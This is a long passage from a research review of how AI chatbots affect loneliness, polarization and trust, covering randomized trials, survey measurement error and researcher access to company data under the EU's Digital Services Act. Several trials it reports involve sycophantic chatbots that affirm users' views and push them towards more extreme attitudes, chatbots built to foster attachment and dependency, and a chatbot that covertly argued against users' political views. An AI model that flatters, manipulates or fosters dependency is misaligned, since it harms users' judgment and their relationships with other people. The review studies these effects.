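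Malta offers residents a free year of a paid AI subscription if they complete a free course. People who finish the course are probably more curious about AI than their neighbours and may have more free time, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Comparing all Maltese residents with people in another country would avoid this problem, but it would understate the effect because it would include residents who didn't take the course. Since anyone can use a basic chatbot without paying, the scheme mainly shows the effect of better access to AI rather than the effect of AI itself.

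Chatbot contracts at American universities may offer a closer parallel to Facebook's launch. California State University announced in February 2025 that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students, and other universities have signed similar contracts at different times. The student health survey that Braghieri and colleagues used still runs in a revised form. Researchers with a list of contract dates could repeat much of the Facebook design, but the change in use would be far smaller than with Facebook because most students could already get a chatbot for free.

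Companies often release products in some countries first. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the European Union that July. Meta's assistant spread across its apps in the United States in April 2024 but reached the European Union only in March 2025. The second gap is more useful because it lasted eleven months and the assistant appeared inside apps such as WhatsApp, where people who had never looked for a chatbot would come across it. But ChatGPT was available on both sides of the Atlantic throughout, and the European Social Survey, which runs every two years, had little chance of measuring trust just before and just after the gap.

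The most promising way to measure AI's effect on loneliness may be to study people who lost access to it. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. If a survey recorded exact ages, researchers could compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the change. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, about 9% of American teenagers said they used the service. If losing it changed these users' loneliness by 0.2 SD, the average for all teenagers would move by less than 0.02 SD, and detecting that would require a sample of tens of thousands. Researchers with a panel that had asked about Character.AI use before November 2025 could analyze the users separately and would need only a few hundred in each age group.

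## Experiments that give people AI or take it away

Events such as Italy's ChatGPT block change too few people's behaviour to reveal much about loneliness or trust. In a randomized experiment, most people in one group change their use, so a few hundred participants can be enough to detect an effect that a national survey would miss.

Most trials of this kind have measured loneliness over two to four weeks. One found that people became less lonely when they gave up AI. Several found that giving people a chatbot made no clear difference, which doesn't contradict the first result.

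### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrowed the design of the Facebook deactivation studies. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. The one-day group was the control, and it gave up AI briefly so that fewer people would drop out or tailor their answers to what the researchers seemed to expect. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

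Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. People in the fourteen-day group also saw others in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt more socially supported (by 0.10 SD). The gap in daily social contact widened over time. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small interactions, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Participants described this in only 7.7% of the written answers about how their social lives had changed, and reported little or no change in 42%.

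Two weeks after the fourteen-day group could use AI again, its members were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. Only 442 people answered this survey, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, so the effect may not have grown. It is unclear why the effect lasted. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, but among the 326 people who shared their usage data, the two groups' AI use did not differ significantly.

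The result at two weeks is only moderately strong evidence. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD and a minimum detectable change of 0.13 SD. An estimate smaller than about 0.09 SD would not have been significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate would have been at least 75% too large.

Dropout was also uneven. In the fourteen-day group, whose members could earn an $80 bonus for complying, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the control group, where the bonus was $5.71. If the most sociable control members were too busy to finish, those who remained would look lonelier and the benefit of giving up AI would look too large. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, which makes a large bias less likely. Participants also knew whether they had given up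 AI, and some may have reported the improvement they thought they should feel.

### A month of conversations

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers were mostly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

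They varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with warmth, humour and claims to have feelings, then added or subtracted it at different strengths. This produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

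People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points. People with a warm version nevertheless stayed more attached to it. They were 6 points sadder on average when each week's conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the study, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot.

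The warm versions did not improve people's psychological or social health. Social health differed by 0.04 SD between people who used the warm and cold versions (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10), which rules out all but very small harm from the warmth itself. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over the month, they came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder about stopping. That share means little by itself, since about a quarter of people would show this pattern if liking and sadness each rose or fell at random. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

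Everyone in these comparisons talked to some version of the chatbot for a month. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a second trial, in which 1,506 other people talked to it only once and answered the health questions again about a month later. People who had discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than this group, and people who had discussed personal matters had about the same. Personal conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than done harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so the groups may have differed from the start.

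*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also compared chatbot users with one another. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). After four weeks, these conditions made no significant difference to loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

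Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. But Fang and colleagues asked for only about five minutes of use a day and left any further use up to the participants, so loneliness may have led to the extra use. Evidence from household panels has the same weakness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting a first-year student they didn't know, or writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness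 Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed less empathy in return. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that some students in the human pairs may have become less lonely because they had made a friend on campus, which a chatbot can't be. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that these pairs met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of the participants in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Most students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the trial doesn't show what a chatbot would do for an isolated elderly person.

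Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships.

How a chatbot behaves may matter more than whether people have one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults either to discuss personal dilemmas over three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot (one that readily affirms the user's views), a neutral one or a challenging one, or to have no assigned chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one (a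 difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent just as much time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which agreement could do harm, such as a plan to end a friendship, so ordinary use may have a smaller effect. The finding also compares sycophantic AI with neutral AI, so it can't show whether using AI at all made people less satisfied.

### Why the results can differ

| Trial | People | Length | Main comparison | Loneliness or social health | Minimum detectable difference |
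|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or 1 day | Less lonely without AI, by 0.10 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No significant difference | 0.09 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or voice, type of conversation | No significant difference | About 0.16 SD |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot, human partner or journal | Less lonely only with a human partner | About 0.28 SD |
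| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No significant difference | About 0.30 SD |

The first two figures in the last column are calculated from the reported results. The others assume groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.7 between people's first and last answers. The last three trials in the table would usually have missed an effect of 0.10 SD, so their null results do not contradict Zhao and colleagues. Kirk and colleagues could have detected an effect of that size, but only if it differed between warm and cold versions, because any harm that all versions did equally would have cancelled out.

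Taking AI away is also different from introducing it. Participants in the deactivation trial had been using ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day and had built habits around it, so they had to get recipes and ideas somewhere else when they lost it. Someone who adds a five-minute conversation to their day doesn't have to stop asking colleagues for help, and may already use another chatbot for practical tasks. Part of the effect of removal may also come from the novelty of a break, and could fade if the break continued.

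The two kinds of trial also involved different uses of AI. A friendly chatbot might comfort people a little, while a practical assistant might replace some of their small conversations with other people. If the same person experiences both effects, a trial of companionship would find no harm, yet a trial in which people gave up all their AI tools could find that they became less lonely.

The volunteers also differed between studies, so an effect found in one group could easily be absent in another. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, invited 1,250 and ended up with 625. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone whose job or peace of mind depended on it. If those people would have become lonelier without AI, the study makes giving it up look better than it would be for heavy users on average. Li and colleagues studied students surrounded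 by potential friends, while Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the British population in age, gender and race.

### What an effect of 0.10 SD would do to a national average

Suppose a fifth of adults use AI much as the participants in the deactivation trial did, that it makes them 0.10 SD lonelier, and that it doesn't affect anyone else. The national average then rises by

$$0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.02 \text{ SD}$$

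Rearranging the formula for the minimum detectable change gives the number of people a survey must interview in each wave:

$$n = 2 \times \text{design effect} \times \left(\frac{2.8}{\text{change in SD}}\right)^2 = 2 \times 1.5 \times \left(\frac{2.8}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 59{,}000$$

That is nearly 18 times as many people as the General Social Survey interviewed in 2024. The estimate is very uncertain, because the trial's 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. A survey would need about 17,000 people per wave if the effect were at the upper end of that interval, and nearly five million if it were at the lower end.

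An effect limited to people who use AI for companionship or emotional support would be even harder to detect. In the British trial, 8% of participants had been using AI this way every week. If this made them 0.10 SD lonelier, average loneliness nationally would rise by 0.008 SD, and a survey would need about 370,000 people per wave to detect the change.

A panel that records who uses AI can avoid most of this dilution by comparing users with non-users directly. With the same design effect and a correlation of 0.5 between waves, about 7,400 people would be enough to detect a 0.10 SD difference between a fifth who took up AI and four-fifths who didn't. A trial would still give stronger evidence that AI caused the difference.

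A change of 0.02 SD could matter. If a quarter of adults count as lonely by a fixed threshold, an increase in loneliness of that size would raise the share to about 25.6%. In the United States, that would mean more than 1.5 million additional lonely adults, though a national survey would probably not detect the change.

### Trials of polarization and trust

Far fewer trials have measured political beliefs over time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is an important exception. In this field experiment, 3,160 people used an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The quiet persuasion had little effect on their views.

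This suggests that a company that slanted its chatbot's answers on a single policy might not change many minds, which is reassuring. Laboratory studies in which people agree to debate politics with a chatbot have found larger effects, but people may seldom discuss a given policy when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. The result is less informative about belief polarization, because a chatbot that argues against everyone's views would, if it worked, bring opposing groups closer together. A chatbot would have to reinforce what each side already believes to drive them apart.

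Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility more directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. If supporters of both parties become more extreme in opposite directions, the average distance between the parties grows. The experiments don't establish whether the effect lasts over weeks of ordinary use.

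AI might also reduce polarization. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a two-wave experiment on American partisans that began in September 2025 and measured affective and attitude polarization. The chatbot broke partisan stereotypes by representing the user's own party while disagreeing with them, or representing the other party while agreeing with them.

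In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In one study, a ten-minute conversation about environmental policy raised people's ratings of the other party's supporters by 4.3 degrees. In another, people either talked to the chatbot about immigration or chatted about cats and dogs, then chose between three minutes with a real political opponent and three minutes contemplating their own death. Among those who discussed immigration, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% of those who chatted about cats and dogs.

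In a follow-up of 1,104 Democrats, the conversation increased warmth toward Republicans by 0.46 SD immediately, but a week later the increase was only 0.05 SD and not statistically significant. When Lira Luttges and colleagues combined this study with an earlier one, the effect after a week was 0.12 SD. Using only the immediate result to predict a national trend could therefore overstate the change by a factor of four to nine. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but this trial tested only one.

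These experiments have rarely measured social trust. None of the loneliness trials above used the standard question, whether most people can be trusted, as a main outcome. The trial of AI-ranked social media feeds found a small rise in trust, but it didn't involve conversations with chatbots. The closest trial in progress may be one described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*. It is following people for several months of 2026 to see whether using AI changes how they judge others and how willing they are to help or harm them. Adding the trust question to trials like this would cost little and let researchers compare the results with half a century of survey data.

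### Effects that individual trials miss

Some effects of AI may build up over years as people reorganise their lives around it. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had been using ChatGPT for longer became less lonely when they gave it up, relative to similar people in the control group, while daily hours of use made no difference. But the researchers could not assign how long people had already been using ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ in other ways. A trial of a few weeks also can't show whether teenagers who always ask a chatbot for advice will find it harder to ask a friend when they are thirty.

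The deactivation trial also didn't measure effects on people outside it. A participant's call to a friend could have made the friend less lonely, making the total effect larger than the measured one, or left the friend with less time for somebody else, making it smaller. Nobody surveyed the friends, so the trial's data can't distinguish these possibilities.

Some of AI's harms might fall mainly on people who don't use it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and to repair the relationship. If a man never apologises to his sister because a chatbot told him he was right, much of the harm falls on her, even if she has never used AI. A survey of AI users would collect only his account of the conflict.

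These experiments are even less able to measure how AI changes norms and institutions. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks still works in an office where everyone else uses it. If colleagues have stopped expecting questions from one another, or the company has cut the junior staff who used to answer them, one person's giving up AI doesn't restore the old workplace. Likewise, a person who takes up AI in a trial still has friends and clubs that might have disappeared if everyone had taken it up.

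### Longer trials and whole groups

Longer trials could measure slower effects, but paying people to abstain for longer gets expensive. At $40 a week, paying 1,000 people to avoid AI for a year would cost about $2.1 million, not including the cost of interviews. With a control group of the same size and good baseline data, such a trial could detect an effect of about 0.09 SD if everyone complied. In the two-week trial, only 81% of the abstainers who finished had complied fully. If only half complied over a year and the rest used AI as before, the trial would need four times as many people to detect the same effect of abstaining.

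Trials that introduce AI need participants who don't already use it, and such people are becoming scarce. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect deactivation to become more necessary. Researchers could also vary the kind of AI people use. A trial could give some people a less sycophantic chatbot for a year without asking anyone to give up a useful tool, but it would measure the effect of sycophancy, not of AI as a whole.

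To measure effects on non-users, researchers can randomize whole groups, such as workplaces, schools or student residences. In a two-stage design, they randomly decide what share of each group will change its AI use, then randomly choose which members will do so. They measure the spillover by comparing people who didn't change their own use across groups where many, few or no others did. Bruno Crépon and colleagues used this design in 235 French labour markets to study help for young jobseekers, and reported in 2013 that participants gained jobs partly at the expense of other jobseekers. A trial that randomized only individuals would have counted those jobs as a net benefit.

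Group trials need many groups, because people in the same place resemble one another. The design effect is

$$1 + (m - 1) \times \rho$$

where $m$ is the number of people surveyed per group and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between groups. Take 100 workplaces of 50 people. In half of them, 25 randomly chosen people give up AI, and the researchers compare the other 25 with 25 people in each of the remaining workplaces, where nobody gives it up. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, and the smallest detectable spillover is about 0.17 SD. That is larger than the direct effect in the deactivation trial. Detecting a spillover of 0.05 SD would take about 1,100 workplaces.

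Few employers would agree to let half their staff stop using AI. Organisations about to introduce a new tool are more promising, because they could decide by lottery which sites get it first, at little extra cost. Staff still waiting for the tool could use free chatbots, which would reduce the difference between the groups, as they do in Estonia's schools. Even a successful trial would miss changes that affect every site at once, such as the closure of a newspaper that all the participants read.

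## Usage data held by AI companies, and the EU's right of access

Researchers assign AI use in a trial, but in studies based on surveys or public records they have to measure it, and that measurement is usually the weakest part of the study. A panel can measure loneliness well but depend on one question about chatbots that people answer from memory. AI companies have exact records of who used their products and when, but outsiders can rarely see them.

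### How misreporting hides an effect

Suppose a survey asks people whether they use a chatbot every week, and some answer wrongly. If researchers then compare the loneliness of reported users and reported non-users, they get

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true difference} \times (a + b - 1)$$

where $a$ is the share of reported users who really are users, and $b$ is the share of reported non-users who really are non-users. If chatbots make their users lonelier by $d$, the average for reported users rises by only $a \times d$, because some of them don't use chatbots. The average for reported non-users rises by $(1 - b) \times d$, because some of them do. Subtracting one from the other gives the formula.

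If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 60%, the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, so an effect of 0.10 SD looks like 0.05 SD. Detecting it takes four times as many people, so a panel in which a fifth of members report taking up AI would need about 30,000 people instead of 7,400.

A figure of 60% for $b$ is plausible if the question is about AI in general, because so much AI is built into other products. Gallup reported in January 2025 that 99% of US adults had used at least one of six common products with AI features, such as navigation and weather apps, in the past week, but nearly two-thirds didn't realise they had used AI. In the Pew study that tracked the browsing of 900 adults, 58% had come across an AI summary in a Google search within a month. People who contact customer service may not know whether a person or a program is answering them.

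Whether contact with AI counts as exposure depends on the outcome being studied. Someone who reads AI summaries above search results but never talks to a chatbot is exposed for a study of information quality but not for one of companionship. A single question about "using AI" will misclassify them in one of the two studies.

The formula also assumes that wrong answers are unrelated to loneliness, which is doubtful if people are embarrassed about having an AI companion. For example, suppose companions have no effect, and users and non-users both average 4.4 on the nine-point loneliness scale. If the loneliest quarter of users, who average 5.0, hide their use, then the users who admit it average 4.2 and everyone else averages slightly more than 4.4, so companions seem to make people less lonely.

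Survey answers about how much people use a technology are often inaccurate. Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that had both self-reports and logs of people's phone, internet or social media use, and found an average correlation of only 0.38 between the two. If the logs are accurate and the errors in the self-reports are random, a true correlation of 0.10 between use and loneliness would appear as 0.038, and detecting it would take about seven times as many people. Errors can also be systematic. Facebook researchers compared the answers of nearly 50,000 users in 15 countries with the company's logs and found that people overestimated the time they spent on Facebook and underestimated how often they visited (Ernala and colleagues, 2020).

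There is less evidence on how accurately people report their chatbot use. They may remember a conversation better than a glance at their phone, but they may also misreport their use to please the researchers. In the trial that paid Americans to give up AI, participants' later reports of using it less didn't match the logs that some of them shared. Either some people misreported their use or those who shared their logs were unusual.

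### What the companies publish

The best-known company study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and outside economists. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Software removed personal details, and an AI model sorted the messages by topic without any researcher reading them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play.

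These small percentages are only partly reassuring, because they are shares of messages, not of people. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% would be about 340 million. If each person who uses ChatGPT this way sends 100 such messages a week, there are 3.4 million of them, or 0.5% of the 700 million users at the time. If each sends five, there are 68 million, or nearly 10%. Researchers need to know which estimate is closer to the truth to judge how much AI could affect national loneliness.

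The sample also left out people who said they were under 18, people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and deleted conversations. Users with the most personal conversations may be more likely to opt out or delete them, in which case the 1.9% is too low.

Anthropic uses a system called Clio, in which its model Claude summarises conversations, groups similar ones and describes each group. The system drops groups with too few users, so that nobody can be identified from an unusual conversation. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Users' language became slightly more positive over these conversations, but Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether the conversations had lasting effects. Anthropic's Economic Index,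 which is mostly about work, breaks down use by country and US state, so researchers could compare it with regional data on trust.

Neither company's reports can show whether AI made anyone lonelier, because they don't measure loneliness or include people who don't use the product. A partial exception is a 2025 study by OpenAI and MIT researchers, who surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and compared their answers with their conversations, but didn't include non-users. Each company also has data only on its own product. If someone switches from ChatGPT to Gemini, they will appear in OpenAI's data to have stopped using a chatbot, even though their exposure to AI hasn't changed.

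Outsiders have no control over what the companies release either. Each company chooses the categories and the publication date, and it can stop publishing at any time. Social media researchers have already lost access to data this way. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle the following year. She was the lead author of a report on the problem by a British taskforce, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. A loneliness study that needs ten years of data can't rely on companies to keep releasing it voluntarily.

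### Records from people's own devices

Researchers can get usage records from users instead of the companies. In a web-tracking panel, people install software that logs the sites they visit and sometimes the apps they open. The panel covers competing chatbots, includes people who use none, and records the date of each user's first visit to each chatbot.

*EARIE Exclusive* (2026), a podcast from the German economic research institute ZEW, describes a study of the digital activities of about 148,000 people in the United States. What people did online before they first used generative AI predicted regular use better than their demographic characteristics did. This is a problem for studies that estimate AI use from age, education and region, as users of the General Social Survey have to do. Researchers with tracking data could do better by comparing new chatbot users with non-users who had similar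 online habits beforehand, because people with different habits, such as visiting gaming forums or reading recipes, may also differ in loneliness.

Tracking data have gaps too. Bosch and colleagues found that more than 70% of participants in commercial panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy had at least one device that the panel didn't track. A person who uses a chatbot only on an untracked phone looks like a non-user, just as they would if they falsely denied using one in a survey. A list of visited web addresses also shows that someone opened ChatGPT but not what they asked about, such as a spreadsheet or a divorce.

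Data donation can fill this gap. ChatGPT users can download their conversation history, and a research tool can process the file on the participant's computer and send researchers only the dates and topics. The history goes back to the person's first conversation unless they have deleted it or changed accounts. A household panel that did not ask about chatbots in 2023 could still find out when some of its members started using them. However, people are less willing to donate data than to answer questions, as the Dutch LISS panel found with WhatsApp chats.

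Only some panel members need to donate their logs. Suppose a panel asks all its members about chatbot use, and 250 reported users and 250 reported non-users also share their logs. If researchers find from the logs that $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 60%, they can correct the observed difference by dividing it by 0.5. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the 0.5 runs from about 0.43 to 0.57, so an observed difference of 0.05 SD implies a true one of 0.09 to 0.12 SD. That range leaves out the sampling error in the 0.05 itself. The correction doubles that error along with the estimate, so it removes the bias but doesn't make the effect easier to detect. It also fails if people who share logs report their use more accurately than people who refuse.

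### How Article 40 works

The European Union has given researchers a legal right to some company data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates once they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It has two routes:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
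|---|---|---|
| Data | What is publicly accessible on the service | Data the company doesn't make public |
| Who may apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company, under the Commission's supervision | A national regulator |
| Example | Public posts, in real time where technically possible | How often users see AI summaries |

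On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and ask only for what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU. For non-public data, they must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. They don't have to be based in the EU, Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarizing a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

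The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the procedure for non-public data:

1. Researchers work out what to ask for. Companies should publish catalogues of their data, but applicants may also request data that isn't in them. Weller called the catalogues superficial so far.
2. They apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. Each member state has such a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The one in the company's country makes the decision in both cases.
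3. That regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to approve or reject the application, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the safeguards. The company may have to transfer the data, or let researchers analyse them in a secure environment that the data never leave.
5. The company can ask for changes, for example because the data don't exist. It can also propose mediation, but the regulator keeps the final say on the request.

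Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most decisions fall to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough, and those who want personal data must comply with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. That often means formally assessing the risks to the people in the data.

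The list of systemic risks covers some long-run outcomes more clearly than others. It includes serious harm to people's mental well-being, which should cover loneliness, and harm to civic discourse and elections, which should cover polarization and much of information quality. Social trust isn't on the list, so a researcher who wanted to study it would have to argue that falling trust damages civic discourse. A cautious regulator might not accept that argument.

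### The first year of access

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). AI features were among the main subjects. In September, Weller said no application had yet been approved.

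Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one of the rejections in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). With a colleague, they had requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and heard in February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They worked full time at two Dutch universities, but failed to prove they were researchers because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They also hadn't adequately justified the data and time periods or shown that they met the security requirements.

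They concluded that Article 40 is a legal procedure, not a grant application, and that universities should involve their lawyers and security staff from the beginning. The need for such staff will favour large, rich institutions. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants and need grants to pay for the work of getting it.

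The best-known request about AI comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin. In the first week of the new rules, it asked for Google data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read its AI Overviews, the summaries above the results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that the summaries could ruin the sites that produce reliable information. AlgorithmWatch had already tried to get data on chatbots in February 2024, when Article 40 was supposed to take effect, but had to wait 20 months for the detailed rules.

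This investigation is less advanced than *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests. The article says that AlgorithmWatch is already using its access as a vetted researcher. But AlgorithmWatch's own account describes only a request to the German regulator, and Weller said twelve days after the article was published that nobody had been approved.

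If the request succeeds, the data could be much better than anything now available on AI's effect on news traffic. Google has logs for all its users, and it introduced AI Overviews at different times in different countries. In March 2025, it launched them in Germany but not in France. Researchers could compare clicks in the two countries before and after that launch. Economists used a similar method to study Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Researchers would need daily figures by country and type of search, going back to at least 2024.

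Access to public data is further along but varies by platform. According to notes from another talk on Bruns' Snurblog, X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, against X, was partly about researchers' access. The Commission is also responsible for enforcing requests for non-public data, but it can't do so until a regulator has issued one.

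### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU over the six months to March, three and a half times the threshold for designation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' queries, including by searching the web (Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026)). The label is an awkward fit because the DSA has no category for large AI services.

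The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the companies until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties that come with designation. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the maximum fine for a breach at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

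For researchers, the most important open question is whether the duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking but not its messaging. If OpenAI successfully argued for a similar limit, researchers would have a right to data on information quality, including how ChatGPT selects news sources, but not to most of the data on loneliness and how people use ChatGPT for company.

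The argument for wider coverage is that companies must assess the risks of their service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could well count as one. Search and chat would also be hard to separate in practice. Someone can ask about tomorrow's trains, which requires a search, and two messages later ask whether to leave their husband, which doesn't. The same model answers both questions, and information retained from one may affect its answer to the other, so even the search data could be hard to interpret on its own. But the Commission hasn't settled the matter, and a researcher who applies in January can't assume that it will accept the wider reading.

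Public data will help little in studying ChatGPT, because nearly all conversations are private. Researchers will need to request non-public data, and the Irish regulator will decide on those requests because OpenAI's EU subsidiary is in Ireland. Even if the regulator met its deadline, a researcher who applied in early January 2027 would get a decision in about May, four and a half years after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI could then ask for changes to the request.

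The designation also leaves out other chatbots. Peers' summary, updated on 18 October, lists no designation after August. Companion services may never qualify. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, less than half the number it would need in the EU alone to qualify, although its users probably each have far more companionship conversations than ChatGPT users do. A service's size is a poor guide to its effect on its users' loneliness, even though it is a reasonable guide to its effect on elections.

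Developments since September have mostly been favourable to researchers. In October the EU's General Court rejected another company's challenge to its designation, as it had rejected those by Zalando and Amazon, which are both appealing. Peers' list of challenges includes none by OpenAI. Companies have begun to publish their 2026 risk assessments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that generative AI now appears throughout them, whereas a year earlier most companies treated it as an emerging threat. Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. This could help applicants, because a company's data catalogue should include data on the risks it has identified.

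The reports also contain some figures on exposure, but these are not very useful. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It is unclear what share of all AI videos this is, and the number of videos doesn't measure how many people watched them.

### What researchers could ask for

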